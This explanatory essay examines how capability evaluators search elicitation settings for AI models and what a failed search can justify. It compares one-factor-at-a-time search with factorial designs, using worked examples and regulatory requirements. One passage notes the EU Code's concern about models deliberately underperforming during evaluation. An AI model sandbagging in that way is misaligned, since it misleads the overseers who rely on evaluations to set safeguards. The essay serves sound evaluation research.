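# What a failed elicitation search shows: one-factor-at-a-time and global methods in AI capability evaluations

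## Elicitation searches and what a failed search is used to claim

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can and cannot do. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering expert questions in virology, and score the results. The score depends on the test settings as well as the model. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed with a command line, a larger budget and a second try. Evaluators therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, which means bringing out what a trained model can do through prompts, tools, surrounding software, more computation or further training. If they try many settings and the behaviour they are looking for never appears, they have a null result. Evaluators disagree about how much a null result proves, and much of the disagreement is about how the settings were chosen.

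### Capabilities, tendencies and negative claims

A model's capabilities are its skills, and its propensities are what it is inclined to do when it has a choice. A model can have either without the other. Sehwag and colleagues (2026) found in *PropensityBench* that models under pressure often chose tools for high-risk actions even though they could not carry out those actions unaided. Conversely, the think tank CSIS notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model that obediently helps a malicious user can be dangerous without being misaligned.

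How hard an evaluator should push depends on whether the test measures capability or propensity. In a capability evaluation, a success counts however much coaxing it took, because a determined user could do the same coaxing. In a propensity test, heavy coaxing can change the propensity being measured. Capability evaluators also want to know the best an agent can do, rather than its typical score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) contrasts average performance, which takes large samples to estimate, with the best an agent can do when it has the resources to get around incidental failures.

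*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a similar working definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Such a bound is a negative claim that the model lacks an ability or shows it below a stated rate.

Developers need negative claims because their safety policies depend on them. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which typically name capability thresholds and the safeguards a model must have once it crosses one. A model that stays below the threshold can be released with lighter safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list "inability arguments" that the model lacks the dangerous capability among the usual foundations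 of a safety case (a structured argument that a system poses acceptable risk). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states the underlying premise that if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with it.

Regulators rely on the same inference. Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, according to Stelling and colleagues, sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

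### Factors, configurations and interactions

An elicitation factor is a setting the evaluator can vary, and its possible values are its levels. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It also cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by an AISI-led team (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), gives further examples from runs of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger compute budgets than usual. In the table, a token is a word or part of one, and a scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

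| Elicitation factor | One level | Another level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | A plain question | An instruction to break the task into steps |
| Tools | None | A command line and Python |
| Scaffold | Stops when the model's working memory is full | Replaces earlier turns with a summary and carries on |
| Token budget | 64,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
| Reasoning effort | Low | High |
| Attempts | A single submission | Repeated submissions |
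| Feedback | A bare acknowledgement of each answer | A verdict on each answer |
| Safeguards | The model with its usual refusals | A "helpful-only" version that complies with requests |
| Further training | The model as released | The model after fine-tuning on the task in question |

A configuration is a choice of one level for every factor. The baseline is the configuration from which a search starts. Under AISI's protocol, researchers should establish an appropriate baseline. The number of configurations is the product of the number of levels for each factor, so it grows quickly as factors are added. The nine factors above give 512 configurations with just two levels each.

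To see how factors can combine, suppose an evaluator varies only the prompt and the tools, and measures the share of runs in which the model completes a task.

| | No tools | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 30% |
| Stepwise prompt | 20% | 70% |

The command line adds 20 percentage points with the plain prompt and 50 with the stepwise prompt. A factor's main effect is the average change in the outcome when that factor changes, taken over the settings of the other factors. The main effect of the command line is therefore (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 points. The stepwise prompt adds 10 points without the command line and 40 with it, so its main effect is (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points.

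Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. Here the command line adds 30 points more under one prompt than under the other. An evaluator who works one factor at a time (OFAT) starts from a baseline, in this case the plain prompt without tools, and changes a single factor while everything else stays the same. That evaluator sees 10%, 30% and 20%. The remaining cell would be 40% if the two gains simply added up, but it is actually 70%, and the evaluator can learn this only by running it.

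### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs on a given test and how it could perform with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the full gap, because that would require knowing the best possible elicitation, but evaluators can measure how much a score changes when they improve a single setting.

AISI did this with the token budget on a suite of short hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*. It measured the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon of frontier models in 2026 from roughly 2 hours to 14. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would have placed these models well below a threshold of, say, one working day. AISI concludes that a score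 still climbing when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

The gap varies a great deal from task to task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets typical of published evaluations with their own larger ones and found an average gain of about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. The gain was 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning. They treat weak gains as a property of their own protocol, not as proof that scores had hit the models' ceiling, so other scaffolds or tools could still produce larger gains. Their caution seems logically sound to me, since a flat response to one factor is itself a null result.

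### Four claims that a null result may support

Suppose the search is over and the behaviour never appeared. An evaluator might go on to assert any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The behaviour did not appear in these runs.
2. The behaviour is rare in the configurations tested.
3. The behaviour is rare across a stated space of configurations.
4. The behaviour is impossible to bring out by any means.

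The claim that no run showed the behaviour requires only that the runs were scored honestly. The claim that the behaviour is rare in the configurations tested also requires enough runs in each configuration, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail five times in a row about 95% of the time.

A claim about a stated space also needs a reason to think that the untested configurations resemble the tested ones. Four factors with three levels each make 81 configurations. An OFAT search tests the baseline and eight others, so its coverage (the share of configurations tested) is 11%. The claim extends to the other 72 only by assumption. A claim of impossibility also covers settings that nobody listed and methods that nobody has invented yet.

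AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" shows how the claims differ. Attacking it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. If the evaluators had stopped at 10 million, they could truthfully have reported that no run succeeded, and probably that success was rare at the budgets they tried. They could have extended the claim to a wider range of settings only if the budgets in that range also stayed below 30 million tokens, and a claim that success was impossible would have been false.

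Rare behaviour does not always mean weak ability, either. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* notes that agents run into refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures unrelated to the capability under test. A hundred runs that all end in the same refusal are very poor evidence of what the model could do, although they are good evidence of how that configuration behaves.

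Published papers often move from the weaker claims to the stronger ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, while only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on. They argue that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation settings. They did not rerun any of the evaluations, so they cannot tell how many of the conclusions are wrong.

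The dispute is over which of the four claims a given search justifies. Evaluators who change one factor at a time can attribute each change in the outcome to a known cause. Advocates of global methods and combination designs reply that a search must vary factors together to provide much evidence about a whole space. Others hold that a black-box test, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can never establish that a capability is absent. In a related complaint about theory, Voudouris (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how performance changes as a task grows more demanding, just as we measure an object's fragility by finding the force that breaks it. Repeated failures at one level of difficulty do not reveal that relationship.

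### What company frameworks and the EU Code require

Company frameworks contain little that would settle the matter. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, including how well each company justified that its elicitation was comprehensive. On that criterion, OpenAI scored 90% for setting out several elicitation strategies in some depth. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%. Both acknowledged that elicitation should match what realistic attackers can do, and listed methods without quantitative detail. Five companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on a related criterion, which covered how later improvements such as fine-tuning and scaffolding affect the assessment.

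These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it commits to in its framework. Even the high scores are for describing methods well, and an outsider cannot learn from a list of methods which combinations the evaluators ran.

Reports on particular models have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for one model each. It found that five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) mentioned no method. Google DeepMind gave some usable numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI reported custom training, scaffolding and prompting for GPT-5 but did not say which evaluations used which technique, so readers cannot tell which configurations a null result covers.

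The most detailed official requirements are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). Independent experts drafted the code. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence as a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

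Appendix 3 of that chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the evaluation, such as deliberate underperformance. It lists test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as things to adjust. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk, and must also match the expected context of use, for instance by providing equivalent tools.

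In the terms used above, this is closest to the claim about a stated space. That space is what plausible attackers and ordinary users could set up, and evaluators need not rule out every conceivable method. Redwood Research's essay describes the same approach as substitution, in which a red team stands in for the human adversaries and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Evaluators can more easily compare the team's skill and labour with those of a lone attacker than with those of everyone who builds on a model with public weights.

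The appendix also requires evaluation teams to have adequate computing budgets, access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks.

It is much less specific about the design of the search. Evaluations must have internal validity, which the glossary suggests demonstrating through large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated runs under different conditions, including "varying individual parts of model evaluations" such as the strength of prompts. An evaluator could satisfy that wording by changing one setting at a time or several together. Neither the appendix nor the glossary sets a minimum number of configurations or share of combinations that a search must cover.

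## The case for changing one setting at a time

The EU Code's wording allows evaluators to vary one setting at a time, a practice much older than AI. Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, wrote in 1926 that in an experiment "only one question should be asked at a time". That same year the statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Russell had hired, published a plan for a field trial that varied the amount, type and timing of fertiliser together. Textbooks came to favour Fisher's approach. Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, quotes a 1994 textbook on the "final demise" of the one-at-a-time method. But Frey, a mechanical engineer at MIT, also used published data to compare a version of that method with a small factorial design, and the one-at-a-time version did better in many cases.

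### Three procedures that share a name

People use "one at a time" to describe three procedures that can give different numbers for the same system. The earlier example with a command line and a stepwise prompt shows how.

Strict OFAT returns to the baseline after every change. Adaptive OFAT keeps a change that raises the score, undoes one that lowers it, and tries the next factor from there. Removal, which machine-learning researchers call ablation, starts from a full system and takes out each component in turn, putting it back before taking out the next.

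| Procedure | Configurations run, in order | Success rates | Apparent value of the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict OFAT | Baseline; command line only; stepwise prompt only | 10%, 30%, 20% | 20 points |
| Adaptive OFAT | Baseline; command line only; both | 10%, 30%, 70% | 20 points |
| Removal | Both; stepwise prompt only; command line only | 70%, 20%, 30% | 50 points |

An adaptive searcher who tried the prompt first would have credited the command line with 50 points instead of 20. Removing the command line lowers the score by 50 points, and removing the prompt lowers it by 40. These losses sum to more than the 60 points that the two components together add to the baseline, because each loss includes the whole interaction. None of the procedures gives the command line's main effect, which is 35 points.

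Strict OFAT measures how each change affects one particular baseline. Adaptive OFAT searches for a good configuration, and here it finds the best one in three runs. Removal shows which parts a working system needs, so evaluators can't use it after a null result, when they have no working system to take apart.

### Attribution, cost and transcripts

When an evaluator changes one setting and the score moves, only that setting or chance can be responsible. Experimenters who vary many factors in few runs lose this certainty. Seven factors with two levels each make 128 configurations, and a fractional factorial design can estimate all seven main effects from eight of them. But Frey shows that these estimates can mislead. In the standard eight-run plan, factors F and G have matching levels in the first four runs and opposite levels in the last four, while factor A is low in the first four and high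 in the last four. An interaction between F and G therefore looks the same as an effect of A. An evaluator might credit the prompt style with a change caused by an interaction between token budget and scaffold. Strict OFAT cannot produce that mistake, although each of its estimates holds only for the settings the other factors had at the time.

Strict OFAT also covers seven two-level factors in eight runs, compared with 128 for every combination. The saving matters because agent evaluations are expensive. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published an example protocol intended for a small team to complete in around a month for a few million dollars. Few teams could afford to repeat an evaluation of that size for every combination of settings.

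Experiments also get cut short. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), a recording of the lecture that goes with Frey's slides, describes a farm equipment company that had planned about 30 experiments for a new tractor but could produce reports on only about five. Test equipment had broken down, or the engineers had found a good enough solution early and moved on. A half-finished one-at-a-time series is still easy to interpret, because each completed comparison can be understood on its own. Evaluators working towards a release date may value that. But they have less excuse for stopping early than engineers who have found what they wanted, because a search that has found nothing gains from every further run.

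The case for changing one setting at a time is strongest when evaluators choose each change for a reason. An AI agent's run produces a transcript as well as a score, so an evaluator can see that the agent misunderstood a tool or ran out of tokens, and fix that next. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage argued similarly in 1947, in a passage that Frey quotes. They objected that factorial designs use observations on regions of no interest, and recommended adjusting the plan at each stage in light of earlier results. Wang's 2007 MIT thesis, *Sequential optimization through adaptive design of experiments*, puts the idea in Bayesian terms and finds that adaptive OFAT is an efficient response to information that arrives step by step. Wang also argues that experts' knowledge of a process should count as data. On this view, the number of configurations tested understates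 what evaluators have learned from a well-informed search.

### Large effects and noisy runs

Fisher objected to single-question experiments on grounds of precision, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose an evaluator has seven two-level factors and can do eight runs, each with a random error of standard deviation σ. In the eight-run factorial plan, the estimate for each factor is the difference between two averages of four runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Strict OFAT also takes eight runs, but each estimate is the difference between two single runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, so the factorial plan is twice as precise for the same number of runs.

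The statistician Cuthbert Daniel gave the classic reply in his 1973 article "One-at-a-Time Plans". In a passage quoted by Frey, he says that scientists who work in single steps react to their data more quickly. He infers that if they have learned a good deal this way, the effects must be at least three or four times the average random error per trial, which is large enough to see without averaging.

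AI evaluators may struggle to meet this condition. Suppose one trial is 50 attempts at a task, the top of the range Google DeepMind gave for its cybersecurity evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model succeeds about 30% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. Daniel's rule then covers only settings that move the success rate by roughly 19 to 26 points or more. To judge a 10-point effect by the same rule, evaluators would need about 190 to 340 attempts per configuration. METR also warns that success can vary a lot between repeated runs, even when the agent and prompt are identical and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, is zero.

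This noise is more dangerous for negative claims than for positive ones. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task in that configuration, even if the run was lucky, but one unlucky trial can lead an evaluator to discard a helpful setting. In an adaptive search, that setting then stays off for every later comparison.

### How much of the possible gain adaptive OFAT recovers

*A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) compares methods by how much they improve a system rather than how precisely they estimate each effect. It uses 66 measured outcomes from published experiments in which researchers had run every combination of settings, so the best configuration was known in each case. The paper simulates how close adaptive OFAT and a small fractional factorial design would get to that configuration.

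The table shows the average percentage of the possible improvement that each method recovered, according to Frey. The first number in each cell is for adaptive OFAT and the second is for the fractional factorial design. Error is measured relative to the combined effects of the factors. Interactions count as strong when they account for more than about a quarter of those effects.

| Interactions | No error | Error 0.4 | Error 1.0 |
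|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 / 99 | 94 / 94 | 69 / 75 |
| Moderate | 96 / 90 | 86 / 86 | 64 / 70 |
| Strong | 86 / 67 | 77 / 63 | 56 / 50 |
| Dominant | 80 / 39 | 72 / 37 | 59 / 35 |

Adaptive OFAT surprisingly has its largest lead where interactions dominate, even though one-at-a-time methods are usually criticized for ignoring interactions. The fractional design does badly there because its estimates of main effects are mixed with interactions, which leads to the wrong choice of levels. Adaptive OFAT doesn't identify the interactions, but it tests each new change alongside the improvements already kept, so it benefits from many interactions anyway. Even with no error, though, it misses a fifth of the possible gain in the dominant row. The comparison also uses the smallest fractional designs, which are the most prone to mixing main effects with interactions.

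Frey and Hungjen Wang explained the result mathematically in a 2006 paper, whose model Frey sets out in the slides. Each of n factors has a level x of −1 or +1, and the outcome is

y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the factors acting alone, the second covers every pair of factors, and ε is random error. The coefficients and the error come from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations M for the single-factor terms, I for the pairs and E for the error. The search starts at a random configuration, flips each factor once and keeps each flip that appears to help, which takes n + 1 runs.

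The authors say that a search exploits an effect if the effect raises the outcome at the levels finally chosen. For the first factor, the probability that the search exploits its main effect is

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin( M / √(M² + (n − 1)I² + E²/2) )

Under the formula, larger interactions lower the probability. With seven factors, interactions a quarter as large as the main effects, and very little error (E one tenth of M), the probability is 82%. If E rises to equal M, it falls to 76%. If error stays small but interactions are as large as the main effects, it is only 62%, not much better than chance.

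The search also does better than chance on interactions. The probability of exploiting the interaction between the first two factors is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan( I / √(M² + (n − 2)I² + E²/2) )

This comes to about 62% in the same case of large interactions and little error. If the interaction is the largest in the system, the probability can reach about 80%, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. The search catches large effects more often than small ones, so its total gain is better than one would expect from these probabilities. With seven factors, interactions half as large as the main effects, and error a quarter as large, eight runs recover about 80% of the gap between an average configuration and the best of the 128.

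On this model, adaptive OFAT and the eight-run fractional design perform equally well when the error is as large as the main effects and interactions are about a quarter as large. In his lecture, Frey describes that interaction strength as typical of factories and concludes that Daniel's rule was too strict. Engineers who mainly want improvement can work adaptively whenever error is smaller than the main effects. "Main effect" here means the coefficient βᵢ, which is half the change from flipping a factor. By the definition used earlier, the error can therefore be up to about half the main effect.

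The starting point mattered much more than the order in which experimenters tried the factors. In a case study of sheet metal spinning, a process that shapes metal discs into cups and bells, Frey's group simulated engineers who had a 75% chance of guessing the better starting level of each factor. These simulated engineers did better than both the adaptive search from a random start and the factorial design, however large the error. Sudarsanam and Frey (2011), in *Using ensemble techniques to advance adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experimentation*, later proposed running several adaptive searches from different starting points and combining their conclusions. This would suit evaluators who do not trust their baseline, though it requires many of the runs that a single search avoids.

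### Interactions in published engineering experiments

How far these results carry over depends on how often factors interact and in which direction. The broadest engineering evidence comes from Li's 2006 MIT thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, which analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Li examined three regularities that statisticians had already noticed. Effect sparsity means that only a few of the possible effects matter. Hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions. Heredity means that two factors are more likely to interact if they have effects of their own.

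One-at-a-time searches would benefit greatly from heredity, the tendency of factors that matter in combination to matter separately too. Single changes would then point to those factors. The search could still miss a pair of factors that has a large effect only when both are changed.

Li also found a new regularity, that most of the active two-factor interactions were synergistic. When experimenters chose levels to raise the outcome through the main effects, the synergistic interactions raised it further. An adaptive searcher benefits from these interactions during the search, but a strict OFAT evaluator who adds up the separate gains will tend to underestimate the combination, as in the command-line example. If the evaluator then argues that even the best combination would stay below a danger threshold, the underestimate makes the model look safer than it is.

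These data come from engineering, where the people choosing the factors usually understand the physics. They cannot show how often prompts, tools and scaffolds interact.

### What evaluators are told to do

The best-known practical advice resembles adaptive OFAT more than strict OFAT. METR published example guidelines for elicitation alongside its 2024 protocol, describing them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Under these guidelines, evaluators begin with the best scaffold and tools available, including at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. Adaptive searches do best from an informed baseline like this.

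The evaluators then run the model on a development set of practice tasks and sort its failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious failures* have easy fixes that work on nearly every task, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix for the task at hand that may cause trouble on others.

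Evaluators read every run in which the agent fell short and write down why. They fix what they can, run the tasks again and repeat. They may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep emerging, the five most important. On the separate test set, they still correct spurious failures but leave real ones alone.

METR judges whether elicitation is sufficient by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. This is practical, and outsiders can check it by letting a second team try, but it depends on what that team would think of trying. METR acknowledges that even after some effort, it is unclear whether much stronger capabilities would emerge under different circumstances.

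METR's guidelines don't mention interaction effects or factorial designs in their procedure or lists of failures, but some of their examples are interactions. In one, an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before finishing. This careful style hurts under a small token budget but might help under a large one, so an evaluator who tested it only under the small budget would drop it.

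AISI's protocol is closer to a conventional experiment. Researchers set a baseline, identify a type of analysis, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and try to exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. They report both positive and negative results, so colleagues can see what has already failed. AISI's public summary of the checklist does not mention interactions or factorial designs.

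The most recent official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guidance tells evaluators to document every iteration, including what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results, and to record the settings they discarded.

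The network also recommends that evaluators divide their test items into three groups. Perhaps two to five items are for exploration, and another 70–80% are for tuning the prompts and settings. Evaluators should not look at the remaining 20–30% until tuning is over. These percentages are rules of thumb. The split protects the final score from inflation when evaluators pick the best of many settings, but it doesn't ensure that they tried the right ones.

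The network's document does not mention interaction effects or factorial designs either. Its logging rule suits one-at-a-time work, since evaluators can say how a change affected the results only if they made it separately. But a log entry such as "longer reasoning: no improvement" holds only for the prompt, tools and budget in use at the time. If the log recorded the whole configuration at each step, later readers could see which combinations remain untested.

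The network presents its advice as a complement to NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations from the US standards agency. It takes the design principles of comparability, external validity and cost control from that draft. The network's document explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, so it has no rule for what an evaluator can justifiably claim after a failed search.

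### Conditions the defence needs

Frey's results support adaptive OFAT as a way to improve a system, but a claim that a model lacks a capability needs more support. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time in an average configuration and 70% in the best one. A search that recovers 80% of that gap ends at 60%. That is an excellent improvement from eight runs for an engineer, but an evaluator whose danger threshold is 65% would wrongly report that the model is below it. The 80% is also an average over many hypothetical systems. MIT OpenCourseWare's recording shows that in Frey's four case studies, adaptive OFAT achieved between 51% and 87% of the possible improvement when error was high. An evaluator who relies on the method therefore needs a margin between the measured score and the threshold.

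The evaluator also needs a reason to believe that the system resembles those the model describes. Frey and Wang's model allows factors to interact only in pairs, so its guarantees do not apply if an attack works only when an agent has the right tool, enough tokens and a scaffold that keeps working through a long task. The guarantees also do not cover a factor that nobody listed.

Finally, adaptive OFAT needs a score that responds to single changes. Frey's engineers measured quantities such as the dimensions of a metal part, which are rarely exactly the same twice. Evaluators often record only whether the agent completed the task. If the baseline and every single change score zero, the search has no improvement to keep, and adaptive OFAT becomes strict OFAT. Partial credit for intermediate steps or a transcript in which the agent gets further than before can show improvement, but only if some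 single change brings the model measurably closer to success.

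## Why one-at-a-time search can miss a behaviour completely

A strict OFAT search never tests a configuration more than one change from its baseline. If a model shows a behaviour only after two or more changes, an evaluator can repeat the search until the budget runs out and never observe it. Critics of OFAT usually make this point with geometry, which suits settings that vary along a range, but counting is enough when settings are either on or off.

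### The sphere inside the cube

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each uncertain input to a mathematical model contributes to the uncertainty in its output. Modellers often do it by changing one input at a time. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered a geometric proof as a "possibly definitive argument" against this practice.

Suppose there are k factors, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every configuration is then a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 (a square if k is 2). The baseline is at the centre, with every factor at ½. A one-at-a-time step changes only one factor, by at most ½, so every tested point lies in a ball of radius ½ around the centre. This ball just touches the middle of each face of the cube.

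The cube has a volume of 1, so the ball's share of the cube is simply the ball's volume. Pepelyshev (2010), in *Basic properties of unit hypercube*, gives the formula:

V = π^(k/2) × (½)^k / Γ(k/2 + 1)

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, and for even k the term is the factorial of k/2. The share is π/4, or 79%, with two factors; π/6, or 52%, with three; and π⁵ / (120 × 1,024), or 0.25%, with ten.

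The share shrinks as factors are added because the corners move farther from the centre while the ball stays the same size. With k factors, a corner is √k/2 from the centre, which is 0.71 for two factors and 1.58 for ten. A configuration with two factors at their extremes and the rest at their midpoints is 0.71 from the centre however many factors there are, so it is outside the ball.

Starting from a corner, with every setting at its minimum, does not help. The tested points then lie within distance 1 of that corner, and the part of the cube within that distance has the same volume as before.

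### What the geometry proves

*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), a plain-language account of Saltelli's work, describes the ten-factor result as leaving 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. This is misleading because it suggests that the search explored the other 0.25%. A finite set of points has no volume, so by the same measure a million randomly chosen configurations would leave 100% of the cube unexplored.

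The ball is also an arbitrary container. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019), a review that retells the proof, points out that the search stays on a "hypercross" of lines through the centre and so does not explore even the ball. The smallest convex shape containing this cross fills 1/k! of the cube, which for ten factors is about one part in 3.6 million. Neither this share nor the ball's is the probability that an evaluator has missed something.

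The proof shows that OFAT can only test points inside the ball. Of 1,000 configurations drawn at random from the ten-factor cube, we should expect two or three to land inside the ball and the rest to land where OFAT cannot reach. Adding more runs does not loosen this limit. Whether it matters depends on whether the system behaves differently outside the ball, and we can't determine that from geometry.

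The proof also relies on distances between settings, which many elicitation factors don't have. A token budget can be halfway between two others, but there is no obvious midpoint between a plain question and a stepwise prompt, or between having a command line and not having one.

### Counting on/off settings

With k on/off factors there are 2^k configurations, and an OFAT search tests k + 1 of them.

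| Factors | Ball's share of the cube | On/off configurations | Tested by OFAT | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 52% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| 7 | 3.7% | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1,024 | 11 | 1.1% |

A small sample can be informative if it is chosen at random. Opinion pollsters learn a good deal this way from interviewing far less than 1.1% of a country. An OFAT search instead chooses only configurations close to its baseline. If the baseline has all ten factors off, the search tests that baseline and the ten configurations with a single factor on. It tests none of the 45 with two factors on, and none of the 672 with four, five or six on, which make up about two thirds of all configurations.

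Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of levels: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. OFAT tests the first three for every pair, so its pairwise coverage is 75%. However, it never switches on two factors together, so it would miss any behaviour that needs both.

### A behaviour that needs several settings at once

Suppose that an evaluator can switch ten factors on or off, and that a behaviour appears in 60% of runs when m particular factors are all on, whatever the other settings, and never appears otherwise. If m = 3, those factors might be a command line, a large token budget and a particular scaffold.

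An OFAT search from the all-off baseline never turns on more than one factor at a time. If m is two or more, at least one necessary factor is off in every run, so the success rate is exactly zero in all eleven configurations.

| Factors needed (m) | Configurations that show the behaviour | Average rate over all 1,024 | Tested configurations that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 256 | 15% | 0 |
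| 3 | 128 | 7.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.9% | 0 |

An evaluator who changes one factor at a time will almost certainly find a behaviour that needs one factor, but will never find one that needs two. When m is 1, five runs with the right factor changed will all miss the behaviour only about 1% of the time. When m is 2, a quarter of all configurations show the behaviour, but none of the eleven the evaluator tests will show it, whether each is run 50 times or 50,000. The extra runs strengthen the claim that the behaviour is rare in the tested configurations, but they don't support any claim about the whole space, where it appears in 15% of runs on average.

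Saltelli's example in the UABDivulga article is a chemical reaction that explodes only for particular combinations of inputs. Similarly, *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, a June 2026 paper on agents that set up simulation software, rejects one-at-a-time testing of the agent's four components because it would not reveal two components that help only when combined. That is right if the tester adds components one at a time to a bare system, but removing them one at a time from a complete system would at least show that both matter.

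The result also depends on what the evaluator does with a change that makes no difference. Here no change improves the result, so adaptive OFAT keeps none and does no better than strict OFAT. An evaluator who instead keeps every change that doesn't make the result worse will switch on the factors one after another and end with all ten on. This search uses the same number of configurations, eleven, and the behaviour appears once the last necessary factor is on, for any m.

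Starting with every setting on also works, and is faster because the baseline itself shows the behaviour. This supports METR's advice to begin with the best scaffold and tools available. Both remedies assume that no setting interferes with another, but METR's example of the over-careful agent shows that evaluators can't rely on this.

### Small gains that multiply the odds

The example so far is extreme because the behaviour is impossible until the last condition is met, and real models may not work like that. Single changes can also fail to reveal a behaviour when every factor helps by itself, and by the same amount whatever the other settings are.

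The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Even chances have log-odds of 0, and rare events have large negative log-odds. Suppose a model's log-odds of success are −9 at the baseline, and each of five factors adds 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

| Factors on | Log-odds | Success rate | Gain from the last factor |
|---|---|---|---|
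| 0 | −9 | 0.012% | |
| 1 | −7 | 0.09% | 0.08 points |
| 2 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.6 points |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 4 points |
| 4 | −1 | 27% | 22 points |
| 5 | +1 | 73% | 46 points |

An evaluator who runs each of the five single changes 50 times makes 250 attempts, each with a 0.091% chance of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − 0.00091)^250, or about 80%, so the evaluator would probably report a null result even though the model succeeds nearly three times in four with all five settings on.

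Unlike in the previous example, repetition helps here. About 3,300 runs of the single changes would give a 95% chance of at least one success, but one success would only show that the behaviour is possible. To forecast the 73% success rate, the evaluator would need to know how much each change multiplies the odds, which requires measuring the baseline rate of about one success in 8,100 attempts. That is impractical for an agent task that takes hours.

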